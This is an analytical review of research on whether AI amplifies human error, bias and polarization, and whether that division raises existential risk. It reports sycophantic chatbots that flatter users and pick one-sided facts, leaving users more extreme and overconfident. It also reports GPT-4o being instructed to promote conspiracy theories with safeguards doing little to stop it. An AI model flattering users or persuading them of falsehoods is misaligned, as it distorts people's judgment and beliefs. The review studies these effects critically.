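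*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and thought them unbiased. Talking to these chatbots also led people to rate themselves more highly relative to the average person.

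The researchers attributed the change in people's attitudes to one-sided facts and their enjoyment to validation. An assistant that stopped complimenting people could therefore still make them more extreme if it kept choosing facts that supported their views. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the work was a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed.

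It isn't clear whether newer models are less sycophantic. OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on its own tests with GPT-5, released in August 2025. But GPT-5 was among the 11 models Cheng and colleagues tested, and even the least sycophantic of them approved of users far more often than people did. Both results can be true, because a model can stop endorsing false statements and still tell users that they behaved well. All 11 models are old by late 2026 standards, and the same test would have to be run on current models to show whether they have improved.

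Developers have mixed incentives to fix this. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and that participants in the live chat were 13 percent more willing to use the agreeable chatbot again. A company that trained only on such ratings would make the problem worse. But customers who pay for working code or correct medical advice have good reason to want an assistant that contradicts them when they are wrong.

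### When a model learns a bias and returns it

AI can also create a bias in people who didn't start with one. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

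The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it labeled arrays "more sad" 65 percent of the time. They then showed its labels to a new group, who judged each array before seeing the network's label. This group began with almost no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. By the last block of trials, that share had risen to 61 percent.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were noisy. If 53 percent of the training answers are "sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones, the most accurate strategy is to answer "sad" every time. The network did this when Glickman and Sharot trained it on random labels with this slight imbalance. When they used accurate labels with the same imbalance, its bias stayed at 3 points. A model is therefore most likely to exaggerate human bias on questions where human judgments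 are least consistent.

When the researchers replaced the network with people, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer 11 percent of the time when another person disagreed with them, but 33 percent of the time when the AI did. Much of this difference depended on whether participants thought the answers came from an AI. People who saw human answers but believed they were an AI's changed their own 32 percent of the time, almost as often as people who knowingly saw a real AI's answers.

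The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results were white men. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager more often than before. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead of these pictures showed no such change.

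The same work contains the best evidence that AI can also reduce a person's errors. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were traveling to the right, and worked with several algorithms in turn. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 points, and people's own estimates rose by 2 points. Another was always correct, and people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, even though they gave their estimates before seeing its answer. By the researchers' measures, the accurate algorithm improved judgment as much as the biased one distorted it, but people underestimated the biased one's influence.

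So AI can teach people to judge better or worse, depending on its accuracy. The face experiment also completed the feedback loop only once. To show that small errors keep growing, researchers would have to train a second network on the answers of people who had used the first, then repeat the process. Outside the laboratory, people get corrections from other sources, which might stop the errors from growing.

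### Reliance and the habit of checking

An AI assistant can weaken a person's judgment even if it is accurate and never flatters. Checking an answer takes time and helps only when the answer is wrong. If an assistant's error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the average benefit of a check falls tenfold, so people sensibly check less. They then get less practice at finding errors and may be worse at it when an error matters.

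Checking an AI assistant's work less often doesn't necessarily make users worse off. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10 percent of the time and its user catches four errors in five, so the user accepts errors in 2 percent of cases. If a better assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time and the user stops checking, the result is the same. If it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the user accepts fewer errors than before, even without checking. Not checking is more dangerous if the remaining errors fall in the most important cases, or if people must sometimes work without the assistant.

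In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave tested how readily people accept wrong answers from an AI assistant. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, with access to an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, access raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered their accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

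These results show uncritical reliance, but also why people rely on AI. If the two effects stayed the same size, access to the assistant would lower average accuracy only if the assistant were wrong more than 62 percent of the time, and few people would keep using one that was wrong that often.

The evidence on learning is more worrying. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, against 67 percent for the others, and weren't significantly faster at the task. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write their code, but this comparison is only suggestive because there were few participants and they chose how to use the assistant.

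Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, published in 2025. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more practice problems, but did 17 percent worse than other students on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so reliance depends partly on how the chatbot is designed. Reliance also differs from overconfidence, because students who rely on a chatbot may know that they can't do the problems alone.

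### Whether the effects last and reach important decisions

Most of these experiments measured people within minutes of using the AI. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, treats Glickman and Sharot's work as evidence that AI may shape judgment "over time". But the face experiment lasted 300 trials, which doesn't establish whether the bias was still there a week later.

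How much of the effect lasts between conversations matters a great deal for frequent users. Each conversation might make someone one point more convinced that they are right, as in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. If none of that increase remains by the next conversation, the total never exceeds one point. If half remains each time, the total levels off at two points. If nine-tenths remains, it would level off at ten, which is more than a seven-point scale can record. Researchers can't tell from a single session which case applies.

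Errors that AI strengthens may be corrected over time, or they may persist. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's study partly corrected their own bias before any AI was involved, answering "more sad" 57 percent of the time in the first block and 52 percent in later ones. A person who refuses to apologize will also usually hear from the other person in the dispute. But people like agreeable chatbots and want to return to them, and someone who takes every disagreement to a chatbot may hear less from other people.

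It is even harder to generalize from the study by Cheng and colleagues to decisions that could affect millions of people. They chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid distressing participants, and they measured intentions. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. Of those who saw a disapproving reply, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who saw an agreeable one. Writing a message is closer to behavior than stating an intention, but nobody had to send the message.

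A head of government deciding whether to escalate a conflict has advisers, intelligence reports and opponents, any of which might correct an error, but the people around the leader may be afraid to disagree. An AI assistant that agreed with the leader would add little if all the advisers already did, but it could do serious harm if it replaced the one adviser who objected. None of the experiments described here tested a situation like this, so they give little basis for estimating how much AI raises the chance of a catastrophic decision.

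### Wei Dai's human safety problems

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, argued in 2018 that even AI that did what its users really wanted, without sycophancy, might still lead to bad outcomes, because humans have safety problems of their own. An image classifier can work well on pictures like those it learned from but fail on unfamiliar ones, or on pictures someone has found that make it fail. Dai saw no reason to assume that human values are any different. *Human safety problem*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on a narrow range of inputs.

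An obedient AI could take people outside that range in several ways. It might give them power faster than their moral ideas could develop, or invent pleasures they can't resist. When it tries to find out what they most want, it might in effect search for whatever fools their judgment. If they asked it for moral arguments, it might produce wrong but extremely persuasive ones.

Dai gives the example of someone whose computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be conscious. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether it matters if they save it first but never mean to resume it, or if identical creatures exist in other copies. Human instincts developed without such cases. Always leaving the game running isn't a safe choice either, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

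This is a purer case of amplification than sycophancy, which is partly a mild form of misalignment because developers generally don't intend their models to flatter people into error.

One researcher replied to Dai's posts that the comparison with image classifiers seemed weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they want to believe. He thought this check might protect people against other humans but fail against something much better at finding weaknesses.

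Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection. Someone might have a grand theory that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops them from acting on it. That is a good point about the past, but Dai replied that instinct was formed by a narrow range of cases, so it may be no use in new ones.

A more basic objection is that people can't be mistaken about their own values, so it is unclear who could call a new desire a corruption. Dai replied that values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and are almost random elsewhere, and that it would be wrong to treat the random part as what a person really wants. *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a later response, points out that the same change can be a corruption under one ethical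 system and an improvement under another. It adds that living with AI will inevitably change human values, making it increasingly hard to say what they would have been without it. This seems to me the hardest objection to answer because it leaves no agreed way to measure the harm.

 

Other researchers accepted the problem was real but gave it lower priority. One said he was better placed to work on getting AI to try to do what its users want, and another suggested people could leave the problem until later, when AI might help solve it. Dai replied that they should at least acknowledge that somebody will have to solve it. He has since called for evidence of how serious it is. The experiments on flattery and bias provide only a little, because the people in them faced fairly ordinary situations.

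One commenter asked why a very intelligent AI with good aims wouldn't foresee all this and avoid it. Dai answered that some users won't care whether their values change, and an AI that shares their priorities won't try hard to prevent it. Even when a user does care, the AI may need to ask them about some choices but be unable to do so without influencing the answer. Too much caution could leave it hardly able to act, and too little could lead it to change the user's values despite trying not to.

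## Whether AI divides people's beliefs or brings them closer

An assistant that reinforces one person's mistaken beliefs doesn't necessarily divide a population. If it led everyone to the same mistaken belief, people would agree more than before. To find out whether AI divides people, researchers have to compare its effects on people who started out with different views.

### How AI could split a population

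AI could divide people's beliefs most directly through personalization. Two neighbors who read the same newspaper can argue about the same articles. If each of them asks a chatbot about a new tax instead, it may pick different facts for each, and neither sees the other's answer. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to get much better at remembering a user's history and preferences, perhaps over years, and at fitting their answers to them. They also see benefits in this, because a tutor that adapts to its pupil can teach better. The danger comes from giving people different facts, not from explaining the same facts in different ways.

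AI has also made plausible text, pictures and video very easy to produce. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of US news articles. Those articles may well be accurate, but AI can generate a false story in seconds, and a reporter may need a day to disprove it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "epistemic erosion" for the growing difficulty of telling truth from fiction as such content spreads. AI can also speed up checking, though it helps less when the evidence is a document or a witness's account that isn't online.

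Fake accounts mislead people about what other people believe. Someone who sees a thousand accounts posing as members of the opposing party and calling for violence may conclude that the party wants violence. Older automated accounts mostly repeated the same messages, but language models can hold a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use them this way.

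It is much harder to show that such campaigns have divided a country. Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that automated accounts and targeted advertising overwhelm people's ability to judge what is true, and gives the 2016 US election and the Brexit referendum as examples. Both happened before modern chatbots existed. The Brexit example is also weak. Lahlou illustrates it with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, but Britain's data regulator concluded in 2020 that the company had not worked on the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries.

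Fakes can do damage without fooling anyone, because they give people a reason to dismiss real evidence. Suppose a genuine video shows a minister taking a bribe. Before seeing it, one voter thought there was a 50 percent chance that the minister was corrupt, and another thought 5 percent. When fakes are rare, such a video might be 90 times as likely to appear if the minister is guilty as if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the first voter should then be 99 percent sure of his guilt and the second 83 percent. If fakes become easy to make and that ratio falls to 3, the same video leaves the first voter at 75 percent and the second at 14 percent, so only the first thinks he is probably guilty.

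Politicians can take advantage of this. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in which politicians kept more support after a scandal if they falsely called the story misinformation. The false claims worked against written reports but not against video. People still trusted video at the time, and convincing AI video has become far more common since.

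### Eight billion points of view

The most extreme prediction is that AI will give every person a private worldview. Opreto's *The Coming Age of AI*, an undated company blog post, calls these worldviews "idiosophies" and predicts eight billion of them. The writer thinks existing AI could lead people to wipe one another out before artificial general intelligence arrives.

The writer argues that to keep intelligent followers, an ideology needs a large and consistent body of stories, justifications and answers to objections. Until recently, producing all this took many people a long time. Even QAnon, an American conspiracy theory that grew online, needed tens of thousands of contributors. An AI can produce that much justification for one person's opinions on request. It restates users' conclusions in better prose and adds some material from similar thinkers, which moves each user a little further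 in the direction they were already going. People seldom question ideas they think they came up with themselves, so the writer expects these worldviews to become unassailable.

Nearly all of this is argument. The only evidence is the writer's experience of asking a chatbot for words to describe a conclusion already reached. After a couple of tries, the chatbot produced "idiosophy", with a warning that this was not an established concept, and the writer used it anyway. This is an honest and convincing description of how someone can use AI to dress up an existing belief. But the writer then published the idea so that strangers could read it and disagree, which a person sealed inside a private worldview would not do.

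Similar predictions have appeared elsewhere, and because the post is undated, it is unclear which came first. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, written around the launch of Apple's AI features in 2024, warned that personalized agents could shut each user inside an illusory world. VentureBeat's *Weaving reality or warping it* is more cautious about causes. It argues that people have been losing shared moral frameworks since the Enlightenment, and that AI gives this process a new form and speeds it up. Both are opinion pieces, as are the contributions to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, where Stephan Adelson predicts deeper divides over what counts as a fact.

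Social ties are another reason to doubt that division would go this far. People hold many political and religious beliefs partly because their friends and families do, and someone whose worldview nobody else shares has no party or congregation to join. Division into a few large camps seems more likely. It may also be more dangerous in some ways, since people who share beliefs can more easily raise an army than people who each believe something different.

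### Tailored answers and the spread of opinion

A simple model shows what would have to be true for personalized answers to drive people apart. Put everyone's opinion on a scale, and let *x* be one person's distance from the population's average. Suppose an assistant gives that person an answer at a distance *sx* from the same average, and the person moves a fraction *w* of the way toward it. The person's new distance from the average is

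(1 − *w*)*x* + *wsx* = (1 − *w* + *ws*)*x*.

If *s* is 0, everyone gets the same answer, and with *w* at 0.1 the spread of opinion shrinks by 10 percent. If *s* is 1, the assistant repeats each user's own view and the spread stays the same, although people may become more certain. The spread grows only if *s* is greater than 1, meaning that the assistant's answers are more extreme than its users' views. If *s* is 1.5, with *w* still at 0.1, the spread grows by 5 percent.

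An assistant that leans halfway toward each user's opinion would still bring people closer together, so evidence that chatbots adapt their answers to users does not by itself show that they polarize anyone. The Opreto post claims that AI pushes people beyond their present views, and the sycophantic chatbots that Rathje and colleagues tested had that effect on political attitudes. Whether AI polarizes a whole population depends on how many people use it this way and how many use it to look things up.

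The model covers only opinions. Two people could move closer on a question while each relies on sources the other wouldn't accept, and they might then have no way to settle their next disagreement.

### One answer for everybody

Hundreds of millions of people now consult a small number of models trained on much of the same text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) tested many language models and found that those from different companies often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. For example, most of their metaphors for time compared it to a river or a weaver.

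If people take their beliefs from such answers, their beliefs will become more alike. This would help when the answers are right, since people can deal with a danger more easily when they agree on the facts, but they would lose the protection that disagreement gave them when the answers are wrong.

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all consult the same assistant, which is right 90 percent of the time, and vote as it advises. Each person is now much more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent of cases, all 101 people are wrong and none of them has a reason to object.

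Real people's errors are never fully independent, so real groups lose less than this. An assistant that was right 99 percent of the time would also beat the independent voters. The danger is greatest on questions where wrong answers take a long time to discover, such as how likely a rare disaster is. New models that learn from text written by older ones can also repeat an error and so appear to confirm it. Marchal and colleagues worry that human review of AI-produced knowledge could disappear, and that agents that reorganize archives could influence what later generations can find.

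A society could therefore become less divided and more fragile at the same time. This complicates the amplification argument, because its defenders usually treat the loss of shared belief as the problem. AI that restored shared belief could leave people just as badly prepared for a danger that its answers left out.

### AI designed to change minds

The best experiments concern systems that researchers instructed to persuade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to each person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, compared with people who discussed an unrelated subject, and the reduction lasted at least two months.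 A professional fact-checker rated 99 percent of a sample of the AI's claims true.

The AI's closely tailored arguments moved people with unusual beliefs toward the common view. In terms of the model above, each person received different evidence for the same conclusion.

AI can also use conversation to strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. It raised belief when told to argue for a theory about as effectively as it lowered belief when told to argue against one. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, so the truth has some advantage when the people running the system require accuracy.

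Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had weeks to prepare, with about eight hours of paid research each, and the best could win £1,000.

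The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, the canvassers and AI tried to raise money for Save the Children, and participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21.

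AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it for eight hours, and its fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. If checking one claim takes five minutes, a person would need about three hours to check the claims the unrestricted AI made in 15 minutes.

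Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, though this comparison rests on only 13 group averages and is suggestive at most. These results give little reason to expect that audiences will filter out falsehoods themselves.

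Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. The donation effect had also disappeared after about four and a half months. Reductions in conspiracy belief lasted better, for at least two months, perhaps because a conspiracy theory depends on specific claims that evidence can refute, while people hear new arguments about taxes and immigration every week.

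These results show how persuasive AI can be, but not whether it would divide people, because everyone who discussed a given statement heard arguments for the same side. Of those who had opposed the statement, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. If one system argued for one side to the whole population, it would probably bring opinions closer together, whether or not that side was right. Whoever controlled the system could use this to gain power. If rival parties each used AI to stir up their own supporters, opinions would probably move apart.

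### AI designed to reconcile

Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system to help divided groups find statements they could all accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and picked the one with the broadest predicted support. Members then criticized that statement, and the system revised it.

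More than 5,000 people took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements took account of criticism from minorities while still reflecting the majority's position. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, and a trained professional might have done better. The system also did not check facts, so a group could have used it to agree on something false.

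Other experiments tried to improve how people feel about their political opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot about an issue they cared about. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and position separately, so a Democrat might talk to a "Republican" chatbot that agreed with them. Among people whose chatbot agreed with them, those who talked to one from the other party ended with a smaller gap between how warmly they felt toward each party than those who talked to one from their own. The difference was about 5 points, on an initial average gap of 47.5. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot from the other party also thought that party's views were closer to their own.

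The gap also shrank, by about 3 points, when people talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, mainly because they felt colder toward their own side. By the usual measure, this is less polarization, though few people would call it reconciliation. Participants' positions on the issue did not change in any condition. At least a month later, the only remaining effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party still saw themselves as further from that party.

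*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) found that an AI partner's effect on people's political views depended on the task. When people argued for their own side of an issue with an AI partner, they moved further toward the other side than people did in a comparable task without AI. When they had to argue for the side they opposed, the AI partner made no such difference. Over both tasks combined, AI did not significantly reduce hostility between the two sides.

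Lahlou mentions Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation, as another example of what such tools might do. All of them depend on someone setting them up and on people agreeing to use them. The people most hostile to the other side are probably the least likely to agree.

### What ordinary assistants do

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that nobody has instructed to persuade or reconcile them. There is less evidence about this ordinary use, and the findings are mixed.

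In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with language models that were not told to persuade them. The models favored the Democratic nominee, whose lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after five exchanges. A lean shared across models moves a population in one direction, which is closer to homogenization than to each person having a private worldview.

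On factual questions, chatbots seem to inform people about as well as the internet searches they are replacing, which is mildly good news. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Talking to a chatbot made people more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, to the same extent as searching the internet.

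People may still divide over which AI to trust. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studied about 1.7 million requests for fact-checks on the social network X. The users who asked Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, were more often Republicans, and those who asked its rival Perplexity were more often Democrats. In a separate experiment, fact-checks from both made people's beliefs more accurate. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reaction depended on their party. If this sorting continues, Republicans and Democrats could come to rely on different AIs, much as they now rely on different television channels.

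On present evidence, ordinary assistants are more likely to bring people together than to drive them apart when people use them to look up facts, but experiments on sycophancy found the opposite when users seek support for a contested opinion. Purpose-built systems can do either, depending on who writes the instructions. There is almost no evidence for the prediction of eight billion separate worldviews, although assistants with years of memory about their users are too new for anyone to have tested it properly.

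These studies mostly measured individuals or small groups, often after a single conversation, and mostly in the United States and Britain. They can't show how a whole population changes after years of daily use. They also provide little evidence about what AI replaces. An hour with a mildly biased chatbot might make someone less partisan if it replaces an hour on a very biased website, but more partisan if it replaces a talk with a neighbor who votes the other way. Hackenburg and colleagues list what AI replaces and whether the effects of repeated conversations add up among the main gaps in the research.

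A better test would randomly split several thousand people into two equal groups. For a year, one group would use a personalized assistant and the other would use an assistant that gave everyone the same answers. Researchers could then measure how much beliefs differed within each group, and how many sources of information people on opposite sides both still trusted.

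## How division could lead to an existential catastrophe

To show that division threatens human survival, defenders of the fragmentation argument have to identify a disaster that division makes more likely or harder to stop, and explain why humanity would never recover from it. Most versions of the argument leave out this step, and even a perfect experiment on whether AI divides people would not supply it.

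### Division as a risk factor

Division fits Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, because it can raise the risk of catastrophe without killing anyone itself. His best-known example is war between great powers. Most people would probably survive such a war, but it could lead governments to build more dangerous weapons and to stop cooperating on everything else.

In *The Precipice*, Ord measures how much a factor contributes by comparing two probabilities:

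P(X | f = f_sq) − P(X | f = f_min)

X is an existential catastrophe and f is the level of the factor. The first term is the probability of X at the factor's present level (sq stands for "status quo"), and the second is its probability at the lowest achievable level. If the risk over a century were 10 percent at today's level of division and 8 percent at the lowest achievable level, division would contribute 2 percentage points.

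To assess the amplification argument, we need the same comparison in the other direction. If AI use raises division from f_sq to f_AI, it adds P(X | f = f_AI) − P(X | f = f_sq) to the risk. AI could also reduce division, as Google DeepMind's system for drafting group statements did on a small scale. The EA Forum's short reference entry *existential risk factor* uses "security factor" for anything that makes catastrophe less likely.

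Putting numbers into the formula is mostly guesswork. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord put the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and he thinks great-power war accounts for more than a percentage point of it. There seems to be no comparable estimate for division. Comparing divided countries with united ones wouldn't produce one, because divided countries often have other problems, such as poverty or a recent war, that also make disasters worse.

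In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) applied Ord's concept to AI before ChatGPT existed. They borrowed a distinction between accidents, misuse and "structural" risks, in which an AI system does harm by changing the conditions under which people act, such as when a recommendation algorithm makes voters distrust their health agency. They hypothesized that AI could be an existential risk factor, but they deliberately said little about its benefits, so their work can't show whether AI raises existential risk on balance.

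### Three layers of defence

*Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three stages a danger must go through to kill everyone, with a layer of defence at each. It must start doing damage, which people can prevent. It must then grow into a global catastrophe, which they can stop by responding early enough. Finally, it must reach every last person, and people can be resilient enough for some of them to survive.

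For an engineered virus, prevention might mean controlling who can order dangerous DNA. The response includes quarantines and vaccines. Resilience depends on things like food stores and remote communities that the virus never reaches.

If each of the three layers has a 10 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If division makes each failure 30 percent more likely, each layer's chance of failing rises to 13 percent, and the chance that all three fail rises to 0.13³, or about 0.22 percent. In this example, a fairly modest weakening of every layer more than doubles the risk, though the risk is still small.

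EA Forum's *Defense in depth* points out that if division weakened only one layer, the total would rise to 0.13 percent, whichever layer it was. The fragmentation argument is therefore much stronger if its defenders can show that division weakens all three.

The case that division is dangerous is strongest for the response to a disaster. People have to believe a warning before they act on it, and governments have to share information quickly. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a 2022 study of 177 countries, found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. Countries' official preparedness scores were not meaningfully related to infections. The link with trust is only a correlation, and COVID-19 killed a small fraction of those it infected. A disease that killed half of them might frighten people into cooperating, or into fleeing and hoarding.

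Prevention needs less agreement among the public, because a few hundred officials and scientists can write and enforce a rule about DNA orders, though they need other countries to adopt similar rules. Division could even help resilience, since an island whose people distrust outsiders and close the harbor early may be where people survive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that risk factors may weaken these defences, but the 30 percent in the example above is invented, and a realistic figure for the third layer could be zero.

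### Many small harms and one collapse

Division might also cause harm gradually, in combination with other problems. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, it comes from an abrupt, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-caused harms build up and interact for years. They weaken the economy, politics and public trust until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes a permanent collapse.

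Her illustration takes place in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into household devices and assemble them into networks that attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology and currency. Then the collapse begins:

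1. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once.
2. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI, crash, and people riot.
3. Years of disinformation have left people distrustful, which hampers efforts to restore order.
4. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
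6. Civilization may collapse irreversibly.

Division is only one of several causes in this scenario. It contributes in steps 3 and 5, where it stops people from repairing the damage. Kasirzadeh does not say who launches the cyberattack near the start. If terrorists or a hostile state did, the scenario is partly one of misuse.

The last step in the argument is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local problem that soon disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent, and COVID-19 is an awkward example because the world economy recovered. Rodriguez considered much worse disasters, in which nine in ten people die,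 and still found extinction very unlikely.

Kasirzadeh also answers critics who find her model too complex to use. She thinks the complexity is realistic, and wants regulators to monitor harms across many sectors for signs that those harms are approaching a critical threshold. But she leaves others to work out where such thresholds lie. Until somebody does, it's hard to say whether a particular year's harms have brought the world closer to one.

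Whether AI's damage to society becomes catastrophic can depend on how quickly people repair it. Suppose that each year AI adds 2 units of damage and people repair a fifth of the accumulated damage. The total levels off near 10 units. If division halves the repair rate to a tenth, the total climbs toward 20. If the threshold for catastrophe is 15 units, the divided society crosses it in the fourteenth year and the other never does, even though AI does the same damage to both.

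### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such scenarios get the rate of repair wrong. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh's scenario and accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them. In his view, these scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that makes them better, so the people in them slide toward disaster without noticing or fighting back.

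He doubts this because workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' 2023 contract fight. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the Luddites were.

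Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger worker protections than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI. A harm that overwhelms one might not overwhelm the others, which makes a simultaneous worldwide decline less likely.

He himself proposes that the biggest disruption may come from people *expecting* powerful AI. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Predictions about AI can also make themselves false, if frightened people force governments to stop the development that the predictions depend on. He calls social upheaval caused by the anticipation of advanced AI a "social singularity".

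The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose account allows for temporary recoveries and includes riots and wars, although the riots and wars come late and only make matters worse. The historical examples also give the gradual scenarios some support. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and adds that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

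Resistance to AI could itself create the division the argument describes. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and fortunes depend on AI, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. A country split this way might respond to a pandemic no better than a passive one. He also accepts that some harms become visible only after people depend on their source, as with fossil fuels and climate change, and that having escaped technological traps in the past doesn't guarantee that people will do so again.

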